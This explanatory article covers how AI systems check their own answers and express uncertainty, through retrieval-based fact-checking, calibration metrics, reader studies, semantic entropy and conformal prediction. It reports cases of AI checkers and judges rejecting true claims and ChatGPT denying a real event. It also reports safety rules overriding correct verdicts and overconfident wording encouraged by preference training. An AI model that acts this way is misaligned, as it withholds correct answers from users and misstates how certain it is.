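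The share of claims found to be supported also depends on the source and the checker. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, that share fell by about 20 percentage points. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two checkers to the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other marked 11.0%, but only 8.7% were marked as unsupported by both.

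In programming, an empty search result can be misleading. If a user's code defines its own function, a web search for that function finds nothing, and a checker given only one line may flag the function as the model's invention. Fan and colleagues therefore gave their checker the whole response.

A check can also report that evidence is missing when the model has been given it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, judge 293 claims as supported, refuted or undecided. They first used small collections in which the right passages were easy to find. The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that human annotators had judged supported or refuted, and in 33 of these cases the model had the complete evidence in its prompt.

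The model gave no firm verdict on 15 of the 33 claims. On the other 18, it gave a firm verdict, which the program's safety rules replaced with "not enough information". One rule required an extra review whenever a claim seemed to report someone's words. The program applied this rule to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. On 100 real-world claims, the rules together cut correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

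When the model could search all of Wikipedia, it made the opposite mistake. It was wrong on 51 of the 65 claims that annotators had labelled undecided, and in 48 of those errors it answered "supported" or "refuted". The search had found pages on the right subject, but the model tended to treat them as settling the claim when they did not. Letting an agent choose its own searches raised the number of model calls per claim from one to about 8 to 11, without a clear gain in accuracy.

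### A right answer saved

An invented example shows how an identity check and a separate "not found" verdict work together. A user asks where the potter Helen Marsh was born, and the model correctly answers "Leeds". The search returns two pages, but neither gives the potter's birthplace.

| Page | Check with two verdicts and no identity check | Check with three verdicts and an identity check |
|---|---|---|
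| A swimmer named Helen Marsh, born in Perth | rejects "Leeds", and the revision writes "Perth" | finds a different profession and sets the page aside |
| A gallery's page on the potter, with no birthplace | finds no support and rejects "Leeds" | returns "not found" and leaves "Leeds" in place |

The full check needs both safeguards. If it kept the swimmer's page, it would return "contradicted". If it set that page aside but could return only two verdicts, it would still reject the correct answer because the gallery provides no information on the point.

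The same safeguards would also keep a wrong answer. If the model had answered "Hull", the result would again be "not found", so the system should not present a "not found" answer as confirmed.

### When memory and the page disagree

A page about the right person can still be wrong or out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between retrieved text and a model's memory from conflicts among the retrieved passages. Conflict with memory is the main danger to a correct answer, because the model may replace a correct answer from memory with an incorrect one from the retrieved text.

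In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026), eleven models answered chemistry questions that required linking up to four facts, first from memory and then with repeated searches. On average, 6.7% of the answers that were right from memory became wrong when the model searched. The rate was 14.1% for Mistral Large, 11.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, 3.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

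These are in effect corruption rates, although the models were answering from scratch instead of checking an earlier answer. The researchers suggest that models trained to follow instructions trust supplied text too much, or that an irrelevant page early on misdirects their reasoning, but they did not test these explanations. Retrieval still helped overall. All 11 models failed on the same 356 questions when answering from memory alone, but on only 21 when they could search repeatedly.

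Deliberately false but plausible text does much more damage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the prompt contained highly plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge. It also compares two older studies. In one, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In the other, models followed fluent, coherent counter-evidence 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the false evidence.

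Models are also more likely to adopt a page's error when it matches an answer they were already likely to give. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found this by comparing such errors with equally frequent ones that did not match. A page that names Sydney as Australia's capital would therefore probably mislead a model more often than one that names Darwin.

These experiments did not test outdated pages separately, which may be especially hard to spot because they were once correct. A builder can compare a page's date with the period the question asks about.

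*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) explains that a standard retrieval system puts the retrieved text in the prompt before the model answers, so the text can override the model's knowledge without any record that this happened. A system that answers first and searches afterwards has a record of the model's answer without retrieved text. If a page disagrees with that answer, the system can look for another source before replacing it.

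### Facts newer than the training data

A model can mistake a true event for an invented one if the event happened after its training. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that models were much worse at fact-checking claims from after 2025 than claims from before 2024. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GLM, a Chinese model, were good at recognising false stories about well-known people but unsure about recent events that seemed unlikely. Even with retrieval, they could not assess a substantial share of the claims. Neither paper reports how often models reject true recent events, so the clearest evidence comes from individual cases.

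In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied that the capture had not happened, and Perplexity suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

Two days after the raid, the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center argues in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) that OpenAI could hardly have retrained the model in two days, so the first answer was probably wrong because ChatGPT didn't search. A search tool cannot prevent this error if the system uses the model's outdated knowledge to decide whether to search.

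A checking step can also reject correct information. Churchill (2026), in *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination*, describes a small company that uses AI to filter the news. Its filter found a real announcement by Anthropic about a standard for controlling laboratory equipment, but a second agent called it a probable hallucination because the details seemed odd. Opening Anthropic's own page showed that the announcement was real. Earlier, a panel of AI judges at the company had unanimously rejected a real research finding because its dates were later than their training data. Churchill reports that such rejections stopped after the company gave the judges the current date.

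Builders can apply both remedies with little effort by putting the current date in the prompt and requiring the system to open a source before it rejects an event as invented.

### When agreement between sources counts

A second page that agrees with the first adds evidence only if it could have disagreed. Suppose each page is right 80% of the time, and a wrong page is equally likely to give any of ten wrong answers. Two independent pages seldom make the same mistake, so an answer they agree on is right 99.4% of the time. If the second page is a copy of the first, they always agree, and the answer is still right only 80% of the time. Even a 50% chance that the second page is a copy lowers the 99.4% to about 88%.

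A hundred news sites that reprint one agency report should count as one source. Models do not reliably count this way. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that two small models, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4, counted the reports and ignored a note that they shared one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took such a note into account even when the note was wrong, which led it to reject true news. Removing copies before the model sees them avoids relying on its judgement, but software that finds copies by comparing wording misses some. In the same study, the software missed every copy that a language model had rewritten.

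Checking where the information came from is a better test. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that lets one source strengthen another only if the two differ in who reported the claim, which family of AI model handled it and which earlier source they relied on. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares several ways to handle pages that partly depend on each other, such as keeping one report per source or giving overlapping reports less weight.

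The model's first answer may not be independent of the page used to check it. If the model learned a false date from Wikipedia, finding the same date there doesn't confirm it. Independent sources can also share a misconception, so agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is right.

Agreement is still useful evidence, but requiring it can lead a system to reject correct answers. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) judged scientific claims with the language model Qwen3 and a second model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. When the two agreed, their verdict was right 91.2% of the time, more often than either model's was overall. A cautious rule that relied on agreement fixed 11 of Qwen3's wrong verdicts but overrode 133 right ones, and the system returned "Not Enough Evidence" far more often than that was the correct label. Qwen3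 was right in more than three-quarters of the disagreements, so disagreement was a poor reason to discard its verdict.

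## Asking for a confidence level and telling the reader

When a search neither supports nor contradicts an answer, a system can keep the answer and give the reader a confidence level, which is a number or phrase expressing how likely the answer is to be right. This works only if the confidence level is informative and the reader uses it well. A model may report 90% for nearly everything, and a reader may ignore an accurate warning or drop a correct answer because of it.

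### Getting confidence from a single answer

A language model writes an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is about 0.68. Longer answers get lower products because they have more tokens, so researchers often use an average per token, which here is about 0.88.

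Both figures describe a particular wording. A model that is sure of Australia's capital may divide its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so the probability of either wording understates how sure the model is of the fact. One way to avoid this is to show the model the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability of "true". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used this method for trivia questions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024).

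Users cannot see the token probabilities of most commercial models, but they can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage or choose a phrase such as "almost certain". *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) calls this verbalised confidence, as opposed to probabilistic confidence, which is computed from token probabilities.

Someone who runs the model on their own machines can also train a probe, a simple classifier like the one that used Gemma's internal state to predict its verdicts. To train it to predict whether an answer is right, they need questions with known answers.

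### Where a stated number comes from

A model asked for its confidence might assess its answer then, or it might report an assessment it had already made while answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, Gemma's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon, after which Gemma had to state its confidence without reasoning first. As in the experiment on Gemma's verdicts, the internal state at the line break cannot depend on the instructions that come after it.

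The researchers first identified the direction in Gemma's internal state that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence cases, then pushed the state along it. Doing this at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Doing it at the final colon also changed the stated confidence, but in later layers, 30 to 35. Doing it one token after the line break had no effect.

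They then took a question that Gemma had answered confidently and replaced its internal state at the line break with the state from a low-confidence question. Gemma stated a lower confidence, although the question and answer had not changed. Swapping states between two high-confidence questions had no comparable effect, so the state at the line break seems to contain information about confidence rather than about the content of a particular answer.

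Another experiment cut connections inside the model, using a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Cutting the final colon's connection to the line break changed about 21% of the stated numbers. Cutting its connection to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than cutting an irrelevant connection did. With the longer prompt, cutting the connection to the line break made no difference either, apparently because the information could travel through the roughly 100 tokens in between.

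The evidence therefore favours the second possibility, that Gemma evaluates its answer as it finishes writing, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. Restoring the line-break state in a disrupted model brought back only part of the original confidence, so this is probably the main way it produces a confidence report, but not the only one. The line break had the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B, in mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Magistral Small, which reasons before it answers.

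The stored assessment is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal state at the line break explained 38%. So asking for a number straight after the answer probably doesn't make the model re-examine the answer.

### Calibration and telling right from wrong

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways, which *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review, calls calibration and sensitivity. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

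$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers and |*B*<sub>m</sub>| is the number in bin *m*. An ECE of 0.12 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 12 percentage points on average.

Researchers usually measure sensitivity by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

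Suppose two systems each answer ten questions and get seven right.

| | Confidence in the seven right answers | Confidence in the three wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| System B | 98% | 92% | 0.26 | 1 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, because it reports 70% confidence in each of its ten answers and gets seven right. But all 21 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one are tied in confidence. The reader learns how accurate the system is overall, but not which three answers are wrong.

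System B is badly overconfident. All ten of its answers fall in the 90–100% bin, with an average confidence of 96.2%, but only 70% are correct. Yet a warning on every answer below 95% would flag all three errors and no correct answers. A builder with enough test questions can also fix System B's numbers by displaying 98% as nearly certain and 92% as probably wrong. No such conversion can help System A, which gives every answer 70%, because all its answers would still have the same number.

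In the main experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The model's average token probability was slightly better at picking out errors, with an AUROC of 0.75, although the stated confidence may draw on a richer assessment.

### How well calibrated models are

Early chat models gave poorly calibrated confidence levels. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that the levels were mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, much as people give them in writing. Calibration errors for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna averaged more than 0.37.

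Gemma's 0.12 is a large improvement, though the format matters. On a separate set of questions, the prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9 gave a calibration error of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.68. Smaller models can do much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studies Gemma 3 4B, cites probes of models' internal states that reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance, so the internal states contained useful information that was missing from the stated confidence.

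Newer models also differed in how closely their confidence matched their accuracy on Scientist QA, the test with pairs of similar scientists. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning was overconfident by about 22 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting averaged about 96% confidence, very near its accuracy, though overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others can cancel out in an average. The questions had only two options, so calibration could be different on open questions.

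Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which both human participants and four language models tended to overestimate how well they would do on tasks such as trivia questions, so human confidence is not a high standard of comparison.

Reasoning before stating a number seems to help, although the evidence is thinner. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite work in which step-by-step reasoning made stated confidence more faithful, and Steyvers and colleagues cite a similar result for older models. This may be because written reasoning gives the model new text to evaluate, whereas without it, the model retrieves what it has already stored. But Villavicencio and colleagues, who used reasoning to generate the answers in their own experiment, still warn that models' confidence is often too high when the answer is wrong.

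Post-training may raise a model's confidence. Kalai and colleagues showed that pretraining moves a base model towards calibration, but post-training rewards other things. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) attributes overconfidence partly to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people prefer, because people prefer answers that sound certain. It also cites findings that models are less accurate when they use words that express certainty.

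This mainly explains why models sound as certain as they do, and a model can sound too certain while its token probabilities remain informative. Steyvers and colleagues measured the confidence of GPT-4o mini, a post-trained model, on trivia by the probability it gave to "true". Its AUROC was 0.78, and it was slightly underconfident. Without the same test on its base model, this result doesn't show how much post-training worsened its calibration.

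### What readers conclude from an answer

Users normally see only the text of an answer. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's own confidence that text conveys to them (published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to UC Irvine, 2025). Participants read a question and the model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's own confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
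|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. The overestimate may not be the same size in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

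In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. Readers' trust closely matched the stated confidence. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them spot errors.

To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. There, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Readers who learned that an answer was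 doubtful mostly lacked the knowledge to find a better one.

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could look things up using links and a search tool, and each saw one of four displays.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
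| No confidence shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays lowered the second column of percentages without lowering the first, as a useful display would. With a single score, the first column fell and the second rose, although differences of that size could be due to chance. Shading made people agree with the model more often overall, but there was no sign that it helped them tell correct answers from wrong ones. People who saw scores for each reasoning step clicked fewer links and ran fewer searches, so they may have relied on the scores instead of checking. The result partly reflects the quality of the scores, because an overconfident model will often give wrong answers high scores, leaving them without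 a warning.

### What a warning costs

Warnings can reduce reliance on wrong answers in other settings, but the wording matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." had this effect and an impersonal phrase about uncertainty worked less well. Warnings can also lead readers to reject correct answers, as a checking step can. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced reliance on wrong answers but led people to reject more correct ones.

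General suspicion of chatbots has a similar drawback. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted the chatbot more did better when its first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Giving readers something to check, such as a source, is more useful than giving them a reason to doubt. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources raised reliance on right answers and lowered it on wrong ones. Inconsistencies in explanations also reduced reliance on wrong answers.

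In the largest of these experiments, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw no indicator, some saw sources, and others saw high or low confidence expressed as a label, a percentage or a phrase.

On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated answers marked high confidence at 3.77 and those marked low confidence at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed just as little. The researchers assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answer was right, so the experiment shows how much a label changes people's ratings but not whether an accurate label would help them. Participants also had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the label.

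The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. After that, trust varied with correctness and topic but no longer with the type of indicator. Among people who had seen a confidence level, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. It fell most when a wrong answer had been marked as high confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable, since people mind a confident mistake more than an unnecessary warning.

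In interviews with eight chatbot users, they also found that people disagreed about what "confidence" means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked. For that person, "85% confident" is a reason to skip the check that the number was supposed to prompt. People would be less likely to read a phrase such as "about 15 in 100 answers like this are wrong" that way, though it would be accurate only if the system were calibrated.

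### Full Fact's tests of chatbots

Starting in February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about claims in the news that the charity was about to publish articles on, then asked again after publication. In the first five months, they recorded 39 major errors. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro each described a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real.

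After the articles appeared, some models gave corrected answers, often citing the articles, while others repeated the error. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked to find the 39 errors, so an error rate can't be calculated. The test also used false claims spreading online, which are harder than ordinary questions. Google objected that the test used outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers. OpenAI said that developer access did not represent ordinary ChatGPT, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves.

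*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a later benchmark in which the charity Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. One of its five criteria is whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits. Many answers were accurate, but models sometimes presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A confidence percentage would not help much when an answer is right for readers in one part of the country and wrong for others, because they need to know where the rule applies.

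Full Fact also found a handful of cases in which a model answered inconsistently. Comparing several answers to the same question can reveal inconsistency that a confidence level attached to one answer may not show.

### Warning the reader or replacing the answer

At the rates Gemma showed on trivia, a check on 1,000 answers, 95% of them correct, would reject 19 right answers and 16 wrong ones. If the system replaces all 35, it may correct some of the wrong answers and corrupt some of the right ones. If it keeps them and attaches a warning instead, the correction and corruption rates are both zero, and the outcome depends on what the reader does next.

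A reader who looks up every flagged answer will make 35 checks and find 16 errors, or about one error for every two checks. The other 34 errors make up 3.5% of the unflagged answers, so the absence of a warning does not confirm that an answer is correct.

With a warning on all 1,000 answers, the same reader would need about 20 checks to find each error. Few people would keep checking that much. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, only 14 said they always verified a chatbot's answers. Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers even though every major platform warns that its model can make mistakes. That warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help people decide which ones to check. The same problem limits the advice to err on the side of caution, because each extra warning on a correct answer makes the other warnings less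 informative.

Replacing an answer makes more sense when the system has found a reliable source for the new one, because the reader then gets evidence along with the correction. When a search finds nothing for or against the original answer, a warning is safer, provided the reader has the time and means to check it.

A warning is also easier to act on if it identifies the doubtful part. *U-Lens* (2026) notes that readers of a long answer must otherwise decide for themselves which uncertain passages matter and what to do about them. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted the uncertain passage highlighted, and others wanted to see the relevant excerpt from the source. If asked where the potter Helen Marsh was born, the system could write "Leeds, but I found no source for her birthplace". The reader would then have the correct answer and know what to look up.

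## Keeping several candidate answers

When a system has low confidence in its first answer, it can keep that answer alongside alternatives and choose between them later. Suppose a system is asked for the capital of Australia and first answers "Canberra", then "Sydney" on a second attempt. If it keeps both, it can return to "Canberra" when a search supports it, but if it overwrites the first answer, it has only "Sydney". Keeping candidates does not discard a correct answer, but the system or the reader eventually has to choose one and may choose wrongly.

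### Voting and agreement between samples

The simplest way to choose is a majority vote. The system runs the same question through the model several times, with some randomness in how the model picks words, and returns the most common answer.

Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already gives most often. Suppose only two answers are possible and each of nine samples is independently right 60% of the time. A majority vote is then right 73% of the time. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 27% of the time, which is worse than using a single sample. When the right answer is in the minority, a vote can recover it only if the wrong samples are spread across many different answers.

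The same samples can also show how far to trust an answer. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) assumes that a model that has learned about a subject will repeat the same facts, while invented facts will change between samples. Its best-performing version has four steps.

1. The model writes a response with the randomness turned off.
2. It answers the same prompt another 20 times with the randomness turned on.
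3. A language model compares each sentence of the response with each sample and answers whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1.
4. The average is the sentence's score. A sentence that 15 of the 20 samples support scores 0.25, and a higher score suggests a hallucination.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers then ranked the sentences by score and measured how well the ranking picked out the accurate ones, on a scale where a random order would get 27 and a perfect one 100. SelfCheckGPT got 67, compared with 54 for GPT-3's own token probabilities. Four samples worked nearly as well as 20. Comparing the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, instead of with the 20 samples, raised the result to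 73.

### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers fails when a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped answers by meaning before measuring how widely they spread. Their method samples ten answers and uses a language model to test whether one answer implies another, given the question. If each implies the other, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris", they go in the same group. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, then summarises the sizes of the groups:

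$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of samples in group *i*. When the model's token probabilities are available, the method can weight answers by probability instead of counting them, with similar results. Suppose ten answers about the capital of Australia fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1.

| Meaning | Samples | Share, *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
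| Sydney | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.802 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten samples meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten meant something different. Without grouping the samples by meaning, ten different wordings would give 2.30 even if seven of them named Canberra.

The semantic entropy would also be 0.80 if seven samples were Sydney and two were Canberra, so it can indicate uncertainty but not which candidate is correct.

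Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy without grouping averaged 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.70. The models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and are now old.

Grouping can also raise a false alarm. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

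### Whether an answer survives a small change

A test that needs only two answers takes much less compute. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave models a multiple-choice question, then gave it again with "I don't know" added to the options. The system kept the answer if the model chose it both times and abstained otherwise.

The tests covered four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. On average, the system reduced the share of questions answered wrongly from 40% to 20%. It also withheld right answers to about 9% of all questions, which was about 16% of the right answers.

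The models hardly ever chose "I don't know". On one benchmark, Qwen3 4B changed two of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to a different option. Switching options was therefore the useful sign of uncertainty.

The benefit shrank as models became more accurate, and it disappeared for Qwen3 4B on a common-sense test where the model already scored about 85%. False rejections are again the likely reason. If the average rates held at 95% accuracy, then out of 1,000 answers the check would withhold about 150 right ones and 25 wrong ones. It is therefore better to keep an unstable answer from an accurate model as a candidate than to discard it.

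### How the order of candidates affects a judge

Instead of counting votes, a system can have another model read the candidates and pick one. Reitich tested how much the order of the candidates affects that choice. Llama 3.2 wrote four candidate answers to each of 200 GSM8K mathematics problems, and Qwen 2.5 chose one. Reitich ran the test first with Llama's original answer at the top of the list, then with the same four answers shuffled. The table's counts of fixed and broken answers are calculated from the published rates.

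| | Original answer at the top | Same candidates, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose the candidate at the top | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Judge chose Llama's original answer | 79.0% | 28.0% |
| Wrong original answers fixed | 13 of 52 | 18 of 52 |
| Right original answers broken | 2 of 148 | 12 of 148 |
| Final accuracy | 79.5% | 77.0% |

After shuffling, Qwen still usually chose the top candidate, and it chose Llama's original answer only slightly more often than the 25% expected by chance. Much of its apparent preference for the original answer had come from that answer's position. Shuffling turned only 12 right answers into wrong ones because the other candidates often gave the same result.

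The drop in accuracy is five questions, which could be due to chance, and it combines two opposite effects. Shuffling lost ten right answers on the 81 problems where the candidates differed but none improved on the original, and gained five on the 28 problems where the original was wrong and another candidate was right. Putting the original answer first makes it more likely to be kept, which helps when it is usually right but hurts when a better candidate is available.

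A builder could show the judge the candidates in two orders and accept its choice only if it picks the same answer both times. Reitich did not test this rule and experimented only with small models on arithmetic. But a judge that favours the top of the list would presumably also do so when the answers are names or dates.

### Conformal prediction sets

A system that cannot narrow its candidates to one can return several. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding which ones to keep, so that the set contains a right answer at a rate the builder chooses, such as 90%. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to open questions.

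1. The builder collects questions with known answers, called the calibration sample, and has the model answer each one 20 times.
2. A formula scores every candidate. The score is higher if the model gave the answer with high probability, if the other samples resemble it and if many of them share its meaning.
3. The builder sets a strict cut-off, keeps only the candidates that score above it, and counts the misses, which are questions whose set contains no right answer. The builder then relaxes the cut-off until there are few enough misses.
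4. For a new question, the system samples 20 answers and keeps those that pass the same cut-off.

"Few enough" has an exact meaning. With *n* calibration questions, *m* misses and a target miss rate of α, the cut-off must satisfy

$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 99 calibration questions and a target of 10%, the rule allows at most nine misses. Adding one to both the number of misses and the number of questions treats the new question as if it were a miss. That makes at most ten misses among 100 questions, so if the new question is equally likely to be any of the 100, its chance of being a miss is at most 10%.

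The method's main assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability, is that new questions come from the same mixture as the calibration sample. If the cut-off was set using popular trivia, the guarantee does not cover questions about obscure people.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If a fifth of the questions are about obscure people, a system could include the right answer for half of those and for all the others, and still reach 90%. Nor does the guarantee say which candidate in the set is right. (Papers on conformal prediction call the share of sets with a right answer "coverage", a word that papers on abstention use for the share of questions a system answers.)

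No cut-off can retain an answer that the model never produced. *MiRD* (2026) therefore separates misses where no sample was right from misses where the cut-off removed the right answer. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) shows how much the first kind matters. Three small open models each gave 50 answers per question, and the target was 90%.

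| Model | Sets with a right answer, TriviaQA | Sets with a right answer, SimpleQA | Average size of set, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1% | 36.7% | 1.77 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 81.1% | 34.0% | 2.31 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 67.8% | 20.7% | 1.66 |

In all six cases, the sets contained a right answer exactly as often as the 50 samples did, so a better cut-off could not have helped. The SimpleQA sets were also short, and a reader who saw two candidates might assume that one was right, when usually neither was. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, produced a right answer for only 36.6% of the SimpleQA questions.

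Li and colleagues use the calibration sample to estimate the lowest miss rate that any cut-off could achieve, so the builder can tell in advance whether a target is out of reach. Sampling more answers per question lowers that limit, but by less and less.

Sets can also meet their target miss rate and still be too large to use. In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026), sets built for four-option MMLU questions with a target miss rate of 5% contained an average of about 3.7 options in computer security and 3.8 in high-school computer science, so they ruled out almost nothing. For systems that can give only one answer, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses a calibration sample to limit errors among the answers given, and the system abstains on the rest.

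### When every sample repeats the same mistake

If a model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" all ten times it is asked, the vote is unanimous, the semantic entropy is 0 and SelfCheckGPT flags nothing. Repeated sampling detects errors that vary between samples, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant for errors a model makes consistently.

Models often repeat the same error across samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that all samples agreed on were wrong. Post-training may be part of the cause, since *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may vary their answers little even when they are uncertain. Results therefore differ greatly between tests. Semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.595 in *BEACON* (2026) and was close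 to chance on Scientist QA.

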